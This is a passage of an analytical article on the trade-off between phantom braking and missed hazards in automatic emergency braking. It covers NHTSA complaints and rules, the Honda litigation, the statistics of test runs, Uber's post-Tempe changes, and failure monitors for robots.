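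By then, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints from owners, who alleged a crash in 31 of them and an injury in 50. Adding Honda's records and removing duplicates brought the totals to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. With only 47 crashes, at least 46 of the injury incidents apparently involved no collision. If the reports are accurate, sudden braking alone can hurt people inside the car.

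Tesla owners filed 1.7 complaints with NHTSA per thousand cars, about four times the Honda rate of 0.4. But the Honda complaints include dozens of alleged crashes, while the Tesla complaints include none. Complaint rates are affected by publicity and by how long the cars have been on the road, and they measure annoyance more directly than danger. A mild slowdown that happens every week may lead to more complaints than a single emergency stop, yet be less likely to cause a crash.

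Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or told them it was normal. These accounts are compatible, because a false alarm that depends on a particular bend, sign or angle of sunlight will probably not recur on a dealer's test drive, and a system working as designed will still produce some false alarms. "Normal" operation may include unnecessary braking, and the dispute is about how much of it is acceptable.

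NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) opened the second stage of a separate inquiry into the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA had reviewed reports on 475 vehicles, and three of those reports alleged a crash. Here too, Honda suggested that some customers misunderstood the system, and owners replied that dealers had called the braking normal. As of early December 2026, NHTSA did not appear to have closed either Honda inquiry or obtained a recall through one.

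### What a jury made of false alarms

Honda owners also filed a class action in 2018. By the time of the trial, it had narrowed to the emergency brakes of 2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2020 Accords in certain states. According to *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial*, Honda argued that no emergency braking system can be perfect, that an imperfect one can still prevent rear-end collisions, and that its manuals warned of many limitations. It told the jury that having problems sometimes did not make the system legally defective.

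The argument is sound in that any working threshold will produce some false alarms, but unless someone also sets a limit, it would justify almost any number of them. A warning in a manual does not help much either, because the driver cannot know in advance which shadow or parked car will set off the brakes, and the warning does not reach the driver behind.

Honda also pointed out that owners who had stopped driving their cars could have turned the system off with a button. Doing so would have ended the false braking, but also the protection that Honda defended as the system's main benefit.

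On 31 March 2026, after a two-week trial, the federal jury rejected the contract claims of owners in California and New York. Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) reports that the jury could not agree on a claim under a California consumer protection law. The verdict does not bind NHTSA, which has to decide the separate question of whether the braking poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

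## How safety rules test for both errors

When Elaine Herzberg died in 2018, no federal standard covered automatic emergency braking (AEB). Congress ordered one in the 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. It applies to new cars, SUVs, vans and pickups up to 10,000 pounds. It tests for both missed hazards and false alarms, but the tests for missed hazards are much more thorough.

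### Tests for missed hazards

The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to operate at any speed between 6.2 and 90.1 mph for a vehicle ahead, and between 6.2 and 45.3 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests, the car must give a warning and then brake without touching the target, a dummy car or a mannequin.

| Target | Speed of the tested car | Light |
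|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h (6–50 mph), or 70–100 km/h (43–62 mph) if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h (25–50 mph), or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car 12–40 metres ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h (31 or 50 mph) | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h (6–37 mph) | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
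| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h (6–31 mph) | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h (6–34 mph) | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 10–65 km/h (6–40 mph) | Day and dark |

"Dark" means no more than 0.2 lux, roughly moonlight. In the dark tests, the car must pass with low beams and again with high beams. AEB must also operate between 62 and 90 mph, but no test measures its performance at those speeds.

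None of these tests closely matches the Tempe crash. The standard includes crossings from the left, like Herzberg's, only in daylight, and no crossing test goes above 37 mph, while the Uber car was going about 44 mph. But the road in Tempe was lit, which made detection easier for a camera than on the dark test track.

The test in which a child steps out from behind parked cars leaves the least time to react. The mannequin moves at 5 km/h and comes into view about 2.2 metres from the middle of the car's path, which it reaches 1.6 seconds later. A car doing 50 km/h covers 22 metres in that time and needs about 11 metres to stop at 0.9 g. That leaves about 0.8 seconds to detect the child, decide to brake and build up brake pressure, so a car with a one-second delay like Uber's would fail.

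### Tests for false alarms

The standard has two scenarios in which the car must not brake hard. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it drives between two parked cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. Both tests take place in daylight at 80 km/h (50 mph), with and without the driver braking.

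The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the peak deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. A car can therefore pass despite some phantom braking. At just under 0.25 g, it would lose almost 11 mph in two seconds, which is within the range that Tesla owners typically reported. A false collision warning isn't a failure either, as long as the car doesn't brake hard.

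The plate and the parked cars test for known weaknesses, since metal on the road reflects radar strongly and a parked car is a real obstacle just outside the test car's path. But the general test conditions exclude many of the situations in which drivers have reported phantom braking. The test car must not pass under a bridge or an overhead sign. It drives straight on a dry, almost level track, and testers do not drive it towards a low sun. No scenario includes an oncoming truck.

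These conditions are narrow because the law requires NHTSA to state its standards in objective terms, so that a manufacturer can know in advance what the agency will test. NHTSA acknowledged that the two scenarios were "certainly not comprehensive" but believed they were the most common ones that AEB would encounter. For other scenarios, it relies on defect investigations, which can examine each kind of false braking individually. These investigations are slow, as the four-year Tesla inquiry showed, and start only after the cars are on the road.

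### What a few clean runs can show

The standard does not specify how many times NHTSA will run each test. If testers ran each of the two false-alarm scenarios five times with the driver braking and five times without, a car that never braked falsely would have 20 clean runs.

If a car brakes falsely in a share p of such runs, the chance of seeing no false braking in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

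(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, p is about 3/n. This is the **rule of three**, which also gave the 95 percent confidence limit on the crash risk of the Tesla slowdowns.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate of false braking |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |
| 300,000 | 0.001 percent |

A car that completes 20 test runs without braking for a steel plate could still brake for nearly one plate in seven. The imaginary detector in the base-rate example wrongly fired on 0.1 percent of harmless objects, and 99 percent of its brakings were needless. Ruling out an error rate that high would take 3,000 runs without a false alarm. Ruling out the rate at which half the brakings were justified would take 300,000.

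The evidence looks even weaker when measured in distance. Each run begins five seconds before the car reaches the plate or the parked cars, which is about 111 metres, so 20 runs cover 1.4 miles. If those were ordinary miles, completing them without false braking would only rule out a car that brakes falsely more often than about once every half mile. Showing that a car brakes falsely less than once in 10,000 miles would take 30,000 miles without false braking.

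That comparison is unfair to the track tests, because NHTSA chose difficult situations. If a driver meets a steel plate once every 100 miles, 20 runs over a plate without false braking cover as many plates as 2,000 miles of driving. Those runs would still be consistent with plates alone causing a false braking about every 670 miles. The runs are also not really independent, because the plate, the track and the light hardly change. A car that handles this plate correctly will probably do so every time, but it may still brake for a wet plate on a bend.

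The same arithmetic applies to the tests for missed hazards, but a few runs are more informative there. Twenty clean runs towards a mannequin suggest that the car avoids at least 85 percent of such collisions, which is a large benefit. But a false braking rate of up to 15 percent would be intolerable, because harmless objects are much more common than real hazards.

Only data from the road can measure errors this rare. A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year together cover 300,000 miles in about 15 minutes, but it is hard to decide which of their braking events were false alarms.

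### The UN rule and the off switch

The carmakers asked NHTSA to adopt the European standard instead, according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*. For cars, that standard is UN Regulation No. 152, which is less demanding than NHTSA's rule about missed hazards. A car must completely avoid a stationary vehicle only at speeds up to about 40 km/h (25 mph); above that, it may hit the vehicle at a reduced speed. The regulation also allows a small share of test runs to fail, which NHTSA does not.

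The UN rule addresses false reactions mainly through review of the design. Manufacturers must design the system to minimise false reactions and explain to the approval authority how it handles typical situations, such as a car ahead turning off or an object beside a bend, supporting this with simulations, track tests or road data. This review covers more situations than tests with a steel plate and two parked cars, but it depends on the manufacturer's own evidence and the examiner's judgement. It also suits a system in which an authority approves each model before sale, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own cars.

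The two rules also differ on whether drivers may switch AEB off. The UN rule allows an off switch if it takes at least two deliberate actions and AEB comes back on at the next start. The American standard forbids an off switch except in police vehicles, but it lets AEB switch off when the driver selects tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, or when another system that would interfere with AEB is active. AEB must normally return to its default setting each time the car starts.

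Carmakers asked in their petitions for a switch to turn AEB off, and NHTSA refused. The refusal keeps AEB working for drivers who would have turned it off over a few annoying chimes. But a driver whose car keeps braking for no reason has to wait for the manufacturer or NHTSA to act, which makes the weakness of the false-alarm tests more serious.

### Would a stricter standard cause more phantom braking?

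In 2024, Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for carmakers, petitioned NHTSA to relax the standard. *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis and the supplier Bosch among the other critics.

Their main argument is that at higher speeds a car has to brake earlier to avoid contact, when a collision is less certain. This argument is sound but incomplete. At 0.9 g, a car must begin full braking about 0.6 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle at 25 mph, the highest speed in NHTSA's previous consumer tests, and about 1.3 seconds before at 50 mph. The longer interval leaves more time for the situation to change. Toyota pointed out that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do, and Volkswagen noted that a pedestrian may stop or turn back.

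Carmakers also have to allow for variation between runs. In NHTSA's tests of three vehicles, the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 seconds. A carmaker that must pass every run will set its brakes to act early enough for the slowest run, so on most runs they will act earlier than necessary. The petitioners asked NHTSA to accept, for example, five successes in seven runs, which would have reduced the need to set the brakes so early.

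Toyota and Volkswagen also wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6.2 mph). This would do little to reduce false alarms, because slowing to 10 km/h instead of stopping saves only about 44 centimetres of braking distance at 0.9 g. A car at 80 km/h (50 mph) could therefore start braking only 0.02 seconds later. NHTSA estimated that the change would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate injuries, 3 more serious injuries and 1 more death among pedestrians each year.

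The Alliance's most specific figure came from a simulation of the child stepping out from behind parked cars. In one version of the test, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could react. NHTSA has since corrected this test, which was harder than intended for very narrow vehicles, so the figure may no longer hold. The result suggests that sudden stops could surprise the driver behind, but it does not show that false alarms would become more common, because the simulated car was braking for a child who was actually there.

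NHTSA called the petitioners' claims largely speculative because none of them had estimated how many more false alarms the standard would cause. But the agency had no estimate either. In its cost-benefit analysis, it assumed that the rate would stay the same as in existing cars, which the carmakers disputed. NHTSA has a better argument in the standard's benefits, which it put at 17 to 21 times the costs. Extra false alarms would have to cancel out about 94 percent of those benefits before the standard stopped being worthwhile. That seems unlikely because needless braking rarely leads to a serious crash, though the carmakers also say that NHTSA greatly underestimated the costs.

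The two sides also disagreed about what the test results showed. NHTSA stressed that one model, priced below the market average and not designed for the standard, had avoided contact in nearly every test. The Alliance replied that one car passing some of the time does not show that a whole industry can pass every time. However, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run in IIHS tests at 70 km/h (43 mph) rose quickly, from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models.

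In November 2024, NHTSA clarified some details but rejected the main requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The following January, the group took the dispute to a federal appeals court (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025).

### The proposal to wait until 2031

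On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, according to its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or alter vehicles would have until September 2032. The proposal also clarifies how far test speeds may vary and adds procedures for checking that AEB can detect its own malfunctions.

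NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said "the technology has not progressed as much as expected". In 2024, the agency had cited rapid progress as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029. The test results it now cites are about missed hazards, not phantom braking. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, AEB had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light.

Safety groups replied the same day. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She noted that 39,254 people died in motor vehicle crashes in 2024, over 21 percent more than in 2011, and that about 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB.

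Neither figure is a good measure of the harm from waiting. AEB could not have prevented most of those deaths, and the standard requires much more than having some form of AEB. According to IIHS, the voluntary commitment that put AEB in nearly all new cars used two tests, one at 12 mph and one at 25 mph, and a system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either test or by 5 mph in both.

In an earlier and more useful estimate, NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. By that estimate, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths. The actual number is probably lower, because carmakers are improving AEB anyway and some models will meet the standard early.

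More than 30 organisations had made a similar case in a July 2024 letter against the Alliance's petition, published by the American Public Health Association (2024). They cited an IIHS finding that AEB can reduce front-to-rear crashes with injuries by 56 percent. This is good evidence for AEB but not for the stricter standard, since the finding dates from 2020 and covers older systems. The signatures of Allstate, Liberty Mutual and other insurers are more telling, because insurers pay for rear-end collisions whether a car braked too late or for no reason. They presumably expected the standard to prevent more crashes than it caused.

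NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Comments are due within 60 days of the proposal's official publication. In 2024, the agency said it knew of no source of data on how much the standard would increase false alarms. Carmakers are best placed to supply that data, but they have an interest in a weaker standard. Their counts of false braking would be hard to interpret unless they also reported how many real hazards the same software missed at the same settings.

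## Ways to cut false alarms without ignoring real hazards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed on 20 December 2018, it had changed most of the rules that had failed in Tempe.

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier positions of a reclassified object | Discarded | Kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | May have the goal of crossing |
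| Braking in an emergency | Withheld for one second | Immediate |
| Hard braking when a crash is unavoidable | No | Yes, to make it less severe |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and emergency braking | Off during automated driving | On |

Uber removed the delay gradually, first cutting it to less than a second and testing the effect. This is a sensible way to find out how many false alarms a delay has been filtering out.

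Losing an object's history is still a problem in newer software. In one of the collisions that Hiratsuka and colleagues' simulated emergency brake failed to prevent, the estimated distance to the obstacle jumped. The software discarded its track of the obstacle and started a new one, which delayed braking until about half a second before impact.

### How far Uber's tests support the repairs

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. A car doing 45 mph can stop in 88 metres by braking at about 2.3 m/s², a third of Uber's limit.

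With that much warning there was no emergency, so the simulation did not test the new emergency rules. Its result supports the changes to classification and prediction, but not any one of them in particular, because the new version contained other changes. The engineers had also known for months which crash the software needed to avoid.

Uber also said that false alarms had not caused more hard braking since it removed the delay, but few false alarms require hard braking at its testing limit of 25 mph. If the software falsely detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead, a car doing 25 mph can stop in time by braking at about 3 m/s², which would count as ordinary braking. At 45 mph, the same error would require about 10 m/s² and count as a false emergency.

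The cars also drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, passing the same signs and trees on every lap. Even 1,000 laps without a false emergency would be compatible with an underlying rate of about one every 330 miles, and the NTSB's reports don't say how many miles Uber drove. Uber's statement, as the NTSB records it, was also about removing the delay "coupled with other technical and operational changes", so better tracking may have prevented some false alarms while removing the delay let others through.

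A month before testing resumed, Brad Templeton wrote on 4brad that, according to insiders cited by Business Insider, many of the problems persisted despite the repairs and the software still tracked obstacles poorly.

### Improving the detector before moving the threshold

Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, measured the effect of changing only the threshold. They fitted a golf cart with a radar to locate possible obstacles and a camera to check whether something is there. The software counts the pixels that lie on an edge in that part of the image, since real objects usually have more edges than empty road. They tested the system on 317 images, 159 of which contained an obstacle.

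| Edge pixels required | False alarms | Missed obstacles | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 80 | 1 | 0.796 |
| 8 percent | 24 | 29 | 0.831 |

The higher threshold has the better F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of obstacles detected. Raising the threshold removes 56 false alarms but adds 28 misses, so in this sample it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Harmless objects are far more common on real roads, so the change would prevent more false alarms there for each extra miss, but the car would still miss 18 percent of obstacles.

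The researchers kept the lower threshold. Their cart braked in all 33 staged dangerous situations, but also in all three situations where the object was outside its path. The scores of real and false obstacles overlap too much for either threshold to solve the problem.

In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), Wang, Zhan and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto tried to reduce the overlap. They trained an emergency braking system on recordings from customers' cars. People had labelled only a small part of the data, so a teacher model labelled the rest for a student model. The teacher sometimes labelled ordinary traffic as dangerous, and the student learned the same mistakes. To prevent this, the engineers rejected any confident danger label when a collision was more than ten seconds away. They also stopped using human labels that an early model could not reproduce,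 many of which were for borderline cases.

The results were tested in simulation on 2,000 accidents and 6,000 harmless but misleading situations. The safety score gives full marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for reducing the speed of impact. The comfort score falls when the car slows needlessly.

| Version | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Trained on human labels only | 47.9 | 92.7 |
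| Teacher and student, without the corrections | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Teacher and student, with the corrections | 67.8 | 97.7 |

The uncorrected student was safer than the hand-written rules but braked needlessly more often, as a car with a lower threshold would. The corrected student did better on both measures, which changing the threshold of the same detector could not achieve. However, the braking system was still far from perfect on the accidents, and the results come from a carmaker testing its own product.

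A change that appears to improve a detector can also just make it less sensitive, as a higher threshold would. Hiratsuka and colleagues found that their brake often reacted to cars parked at the kerb. The software drew a box around each car, and from an angle the box was wider than the car and stuck out into the lane. The researchers therefore used only the middle 40 percent of the box's lower edge. In one comparison on recorded drives, with every other setting the same, this reduced false braking from 24 to 15 of 62 harmless runs. But the brake also reacted at least a second before impact in fewer collisions, down from 28 to 24 out of 41, because the narrower outline left out parts of real obstacles.

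### Gentle braking for weak evidence

A car does not have to choose between full braking and none. Suppose that missing a hazard does 1,000 units of harm, needless hard braking does 10 and needless gentle braking does 1. Suppose also that hard braking prevents all the harm of a real hazard and gentle braking prevents half. If the probability of a hazard is p, the expected harm is:

- 1,000p if the car does nothing
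- (1 − p) + 500p if it brakes gently
- 10(1 − p) if it brakes hard

Doing nothing is best when p is below about 0.2 percent, gentle braking between 0.2 and 1.8 percent, and hard braking above that. A car that could only brake hard should do so when p is above about 1 percent. Adding a gentle stage therefore lets the car react to weaker evidence and reduces needless hard braking.

*Vision Zero*, from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, applies this idea to following distance. Ordinary AEB relies on time to collision, which can be misleading. A car three centimetres behind another and going only a centimetre per second faster is three seconds from a collision, so a brake set to act at two seconds does nothing. Mobileye's proposed system instead calculates whether the car could stop in time if the one in front suddenly braked hard, and slows gently if it could not. Mobileye estimates that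 this would prevent roughly 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, but the paper reports no road test of that figure.

A car that slows gently on weak evidence will often slow for nothing, because weak evidence is common. Tesla owners filed thousands of complaints about slowdowns, even though most of those they reported were not full emergency stops. An alert is an even milder response, but it helps only if someone in the car is ready to act, so it is useless in an empty robotaxi.

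Gentle braking also takes time to work. In Tempe, the software predicted no collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for gentle braking to help much. To brake earlier, it would have had to treat its changes of classification as weak evidence of danger.

### Thresholds that depend on the situation

The braking threshold should rise when someone is close behind, as Templeton suggested, and the rise can be large. If a miss does 1,000 units of harm and needless braking on an empty road does 1, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. If a motorcyclist is so close behind that needless braking does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to almost 5 percent.

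The car needs rear-facing sensors, and these can be wrong too. Some of Cruise's robotaxis braked hard because the software misjudged a road user close behind. It may also be unfair to put a pedestrian ahead in more danger because another driver is following too closely. Braking earlier and more gently avoids part of this conflict. The car could also warn the traffic behind by radio, which *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes as a way to start the whole braking process earlier, but this works only if the vehicles behind can receive the warning.

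When a car needs to brake also depends on grip. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes a method that starts braking at a longer time to collision when the road is slippery. At 45 mph, a car that can brake at 9 m/s² must start about 1.1 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. If a wet road allows only 5 m/s², it must start about 2 seconds before. Earlier predictions are less certain, so the car will probably brake needlessly more often in the rain.

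Akula and colleagues found that only 27 percent of the camera's confirmations were correct in evening images, compared with about 77 percent in daytime images, because street lights and reflective surfaces created extra edges. A higher threshold after dark would reduce these errors, but it would also make the car miss more people when human drivers find them hardest to see.

### A second system with its own sensors

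When Uber kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on, it had a system that did not depend on Uber's own software recognising the hazard. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a backup designed for the same purpose. The backup can apply the brakes, and it has its own small computer and its own lidar, mounted low at the front. It takes only the planned path from the main software.

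The backup ignores everything outside the area the car's body will sweep through. In simulated turns with an obstacle at the outer edge of that area, using an exact outline prevented every collision. With a simpler four-sided outline, 36 percent of the collisions still happened, because on tight turns the obstacle often entered the outline too late. Every trial contained a real obstacle, so this test does not show how often either outline would cause false braking.

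A backup adds its own false alarms to the main system's, as happens when either a radar or a camera can trigger the brakes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns of the same problem in a robot monitor with two detectors. A stricter backup has fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards, and the one in the corridor study missed almost a quarter of avoidable crossing collisions. When it did react, it gave the command only 0.35 seconds before impact on average, about as long as the simulated brakes took to reach full force.

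Its designers leave most crossings to the main software, much as Uber left emergencies to its operator. Designers who rely on another layer this way need to test their own layer in cases where the other has failed.

### Driving slower where the detector is weak

Lower speed helps even if the threshold stays the same, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. It is less than a third as long at 25 mph as at 45 mph. Suppose a car with Uber's original limits on braking and jerk recognises a pedestrian 22 metres ahead. It cannot stop in time at 43 mph, but at 25 mph it needs only about 16 metres, so it can brake normally and the emergency rules never apply.

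Waiting for better evidence is also less dangerous at low speed. During a one-second delay, a car travels about 19 metres at 43 mph and 11 metres at 25 mph. Low speed is therefore a sensible condition for testing an immature detector, although testing at low speed also made Uber's statement about false alarms less informative.

Knowing when to slow down is difficult. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists several kinds of monitor for learned driving software, including some that detect scenes unlike the training data and some that try to predict the software's failures. A car could slow down when a monitor gives a warning, but monitors will also give false alarms, and slowing sharply on a highway because the light is unusual is the kind of phantom braking Tesla owners complained about. Slowing over several hundred metres, or keeping the system off roads it handles badly, would be safer.

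### Auditing the braking that a car withholds

When software wrongly withholds braking, the error often goes unnoticed because the driver brakes or the pedestrian steps aside. Engineers can find these cases only if the software logs each action it withholds. Each entry should include the sensor data, the object that caused the alarm, the planned braking, the rule that blocked it, the traffic behind, and what happened over the next several seconds, including anything the driver did.

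The engineers can then replay the event and work out what would have happened without braking. Betschinske and Peters automated this step for emergency braking. Their program moves the car along the path it took but keeps its acceleration constant, as if the driver had not noticed the danger. The other road users follow their recorded paths. If the car would have hit one of them, the braking was necessary. Of 204 usable events produced by their simple emergency brake, the method classified 36 as necessary and 168 as false alarms.

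The method counts doubtful cases as false alarms so that a manufacturer cannot hide needless braking. In an audit of withheld braking, the same rule would make the suppression look better than it was. Auditors should instead count doubtful cases as possible misses until someone has examined them.

Human judgement is not a perfect check either. Three automotive engineers reviewed the events and agreed in only 73 percent of cases on whether the braking was justified. They saw the events only from above, not from the driver's seat. Betschinske and Peters also warn that a reviewer may approve of braking for an object that does not exist if the scene looks dangerous for another reason, so the log has to identify the object.

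For real misses, an audit should also find the cause. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) does this for recorded crashes by calculating the last moment at which braking could have prevented each one, then identifying what delayed braking past that point. The cause may be late detection, for example, or a rule that holds back the brake while the driver could still steer away.

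Whether the one-second delay or late recognition caused the Tempe crash depends on how hard the car was allowed to brake. With full braking, the car had to start braking at least 1.1 seconds before impact. The software recognised the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay was the cause. Within Uber's limits on braking and jerk, the car had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact, so late recognition was the cause. An audit should calculate both times, because otherwise it won't examine the limits themselves.

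Logs of withheld braking still leave out hazards that the software never recognised. Li Auto first ran its new braking software for 10 million kilometres without letting it control the brakes, and specialists reviewed every occasion on which it would have braked. Wang and colleagues report more than 100 justified activations for each false one. Either an excellent detector or a very strict threshold could produce that ratio, and specialists could not determine which from activations alone. Later, with the software controlling the brakes, the cars drove 35 percent further per accident than with the older rules, which is better evidence that it was not simply missing more hazards.

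Reviewing random moments of driving would find few hazards the software missed. If one object in 100,000 is a hazard, a reviewer who checks 10,000 objects has about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one. Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by starting with collisions, sudden braking by the driver and takeovers by a test operator, then checking whether the software had reacted.

### When 90 percent fewer false alarms is a net loss

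Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 real hazards in a year. Its software misses 10 of them and brakes needlessly 1,000 times. After an update, needless braking falls by 90 percent and missed hazards double. The table shows the total harm, using the harm of one false alarm as the unit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 100 |
| Missed hazards | 10 | 20 |
| Harm if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms | 1,500 | 1,100 |
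| Harm if a miss is as bad as 90 false alarms | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Harm if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms | 11,000 | 20,100 |

The update prevents 900 false alarms and adds 10 misses, so it does more harm than good if a miss is worse than 90 false alarms. That threshold depends on the original numbers, so we can't tell from the 90 percent cut in false alarms alone whether the update made the cars safer. If the fleet had started with 100,000 false alarms and the same 10 misses, the update would do more harm than good only if a miss was worse than 9,000 false alarms.

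A rough count of crashes supports the same conclusion. If one needless hard braking in 760 contributes to a crash, as in the Cruise data, the update prevents about 1.2 crashes. If drivers fail to step in for half of the 10 extra misses, the update causes five crashes. Those five may also be more serious, since some of the people hit could be pedestrians.

The manufacturer would notice the drop in false alarms long before the rise in missed hazards. A fall from 1,000 false alarms to 100 is unmistakable, but a rise from 10 misses to 20 could be chance. Even if the true rate had not changed, 30 misses would split at least that unevenly between two equal periods about one time in ten. The share of hazards caught would fall only from 99 to 98 percent, which sounds harmless even though misses have doubled. Manufacturers should therefore report the number of misses as well as the percentage, and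 pool data from enough driving to detect a doubling.

Hiratsuka and colleagues' tuning shows a similar pattern in real test data. The settings they chose cut the number of video frames with false braking by 79 percent, from 769 to 164, compared with the loosest settings in their published comparison. But the brake did not react at least a second before impact in 12 of the 41 collisions, up from 5.

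### The same trade-off in robots

Researchers face the same choice when they build monitors that raise an alarm if a robot with learned behavior seems about to fail its task. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) sets the alarm threshold so that only a small, fixed share of successful runs would cause an alarm, and requires the monitor's score to stay above the threshold for several frames. This controls false alarms directly but does not limit missed failures.

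*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) shows that a monitor can raise few false alarms and still miss most failures. Its monitor keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. In one set of simulated tasks, when the monitor adjusted the threshold after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5 percent of successful runs, but it caught only 29 percent of failures. When it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs, it caught 94 percent of failures, with false alarms at 8.2 percent. One likely reason is that adjusting after failed runs caused the monitor to classify signs of failure as normal.

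*OGAM* (2026) reports results for a monitor that checks whether a robot is attending to the right object. The monitor caught 87 to 100 percent of failures and wrongly stopped 3 to 5 percent of successful runs. In most of the failures it didn't catch, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. Lowering the threshold would do little to catch these failures, because the monitor measures the robot's attention, which was correct.

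*ReAP* (2026) also measures lateness, scoring a missed failure the same as an alarm at the very end of the run. Reports on emergency braking would be more useful if they measured lateness too, since a late reaction can be as bad as none. The paper's accuracy measure averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone. It suits cars less well, because the imaginary detector in the base-rate example would score over 99 percent even though 99 percent of its brakings were needless.
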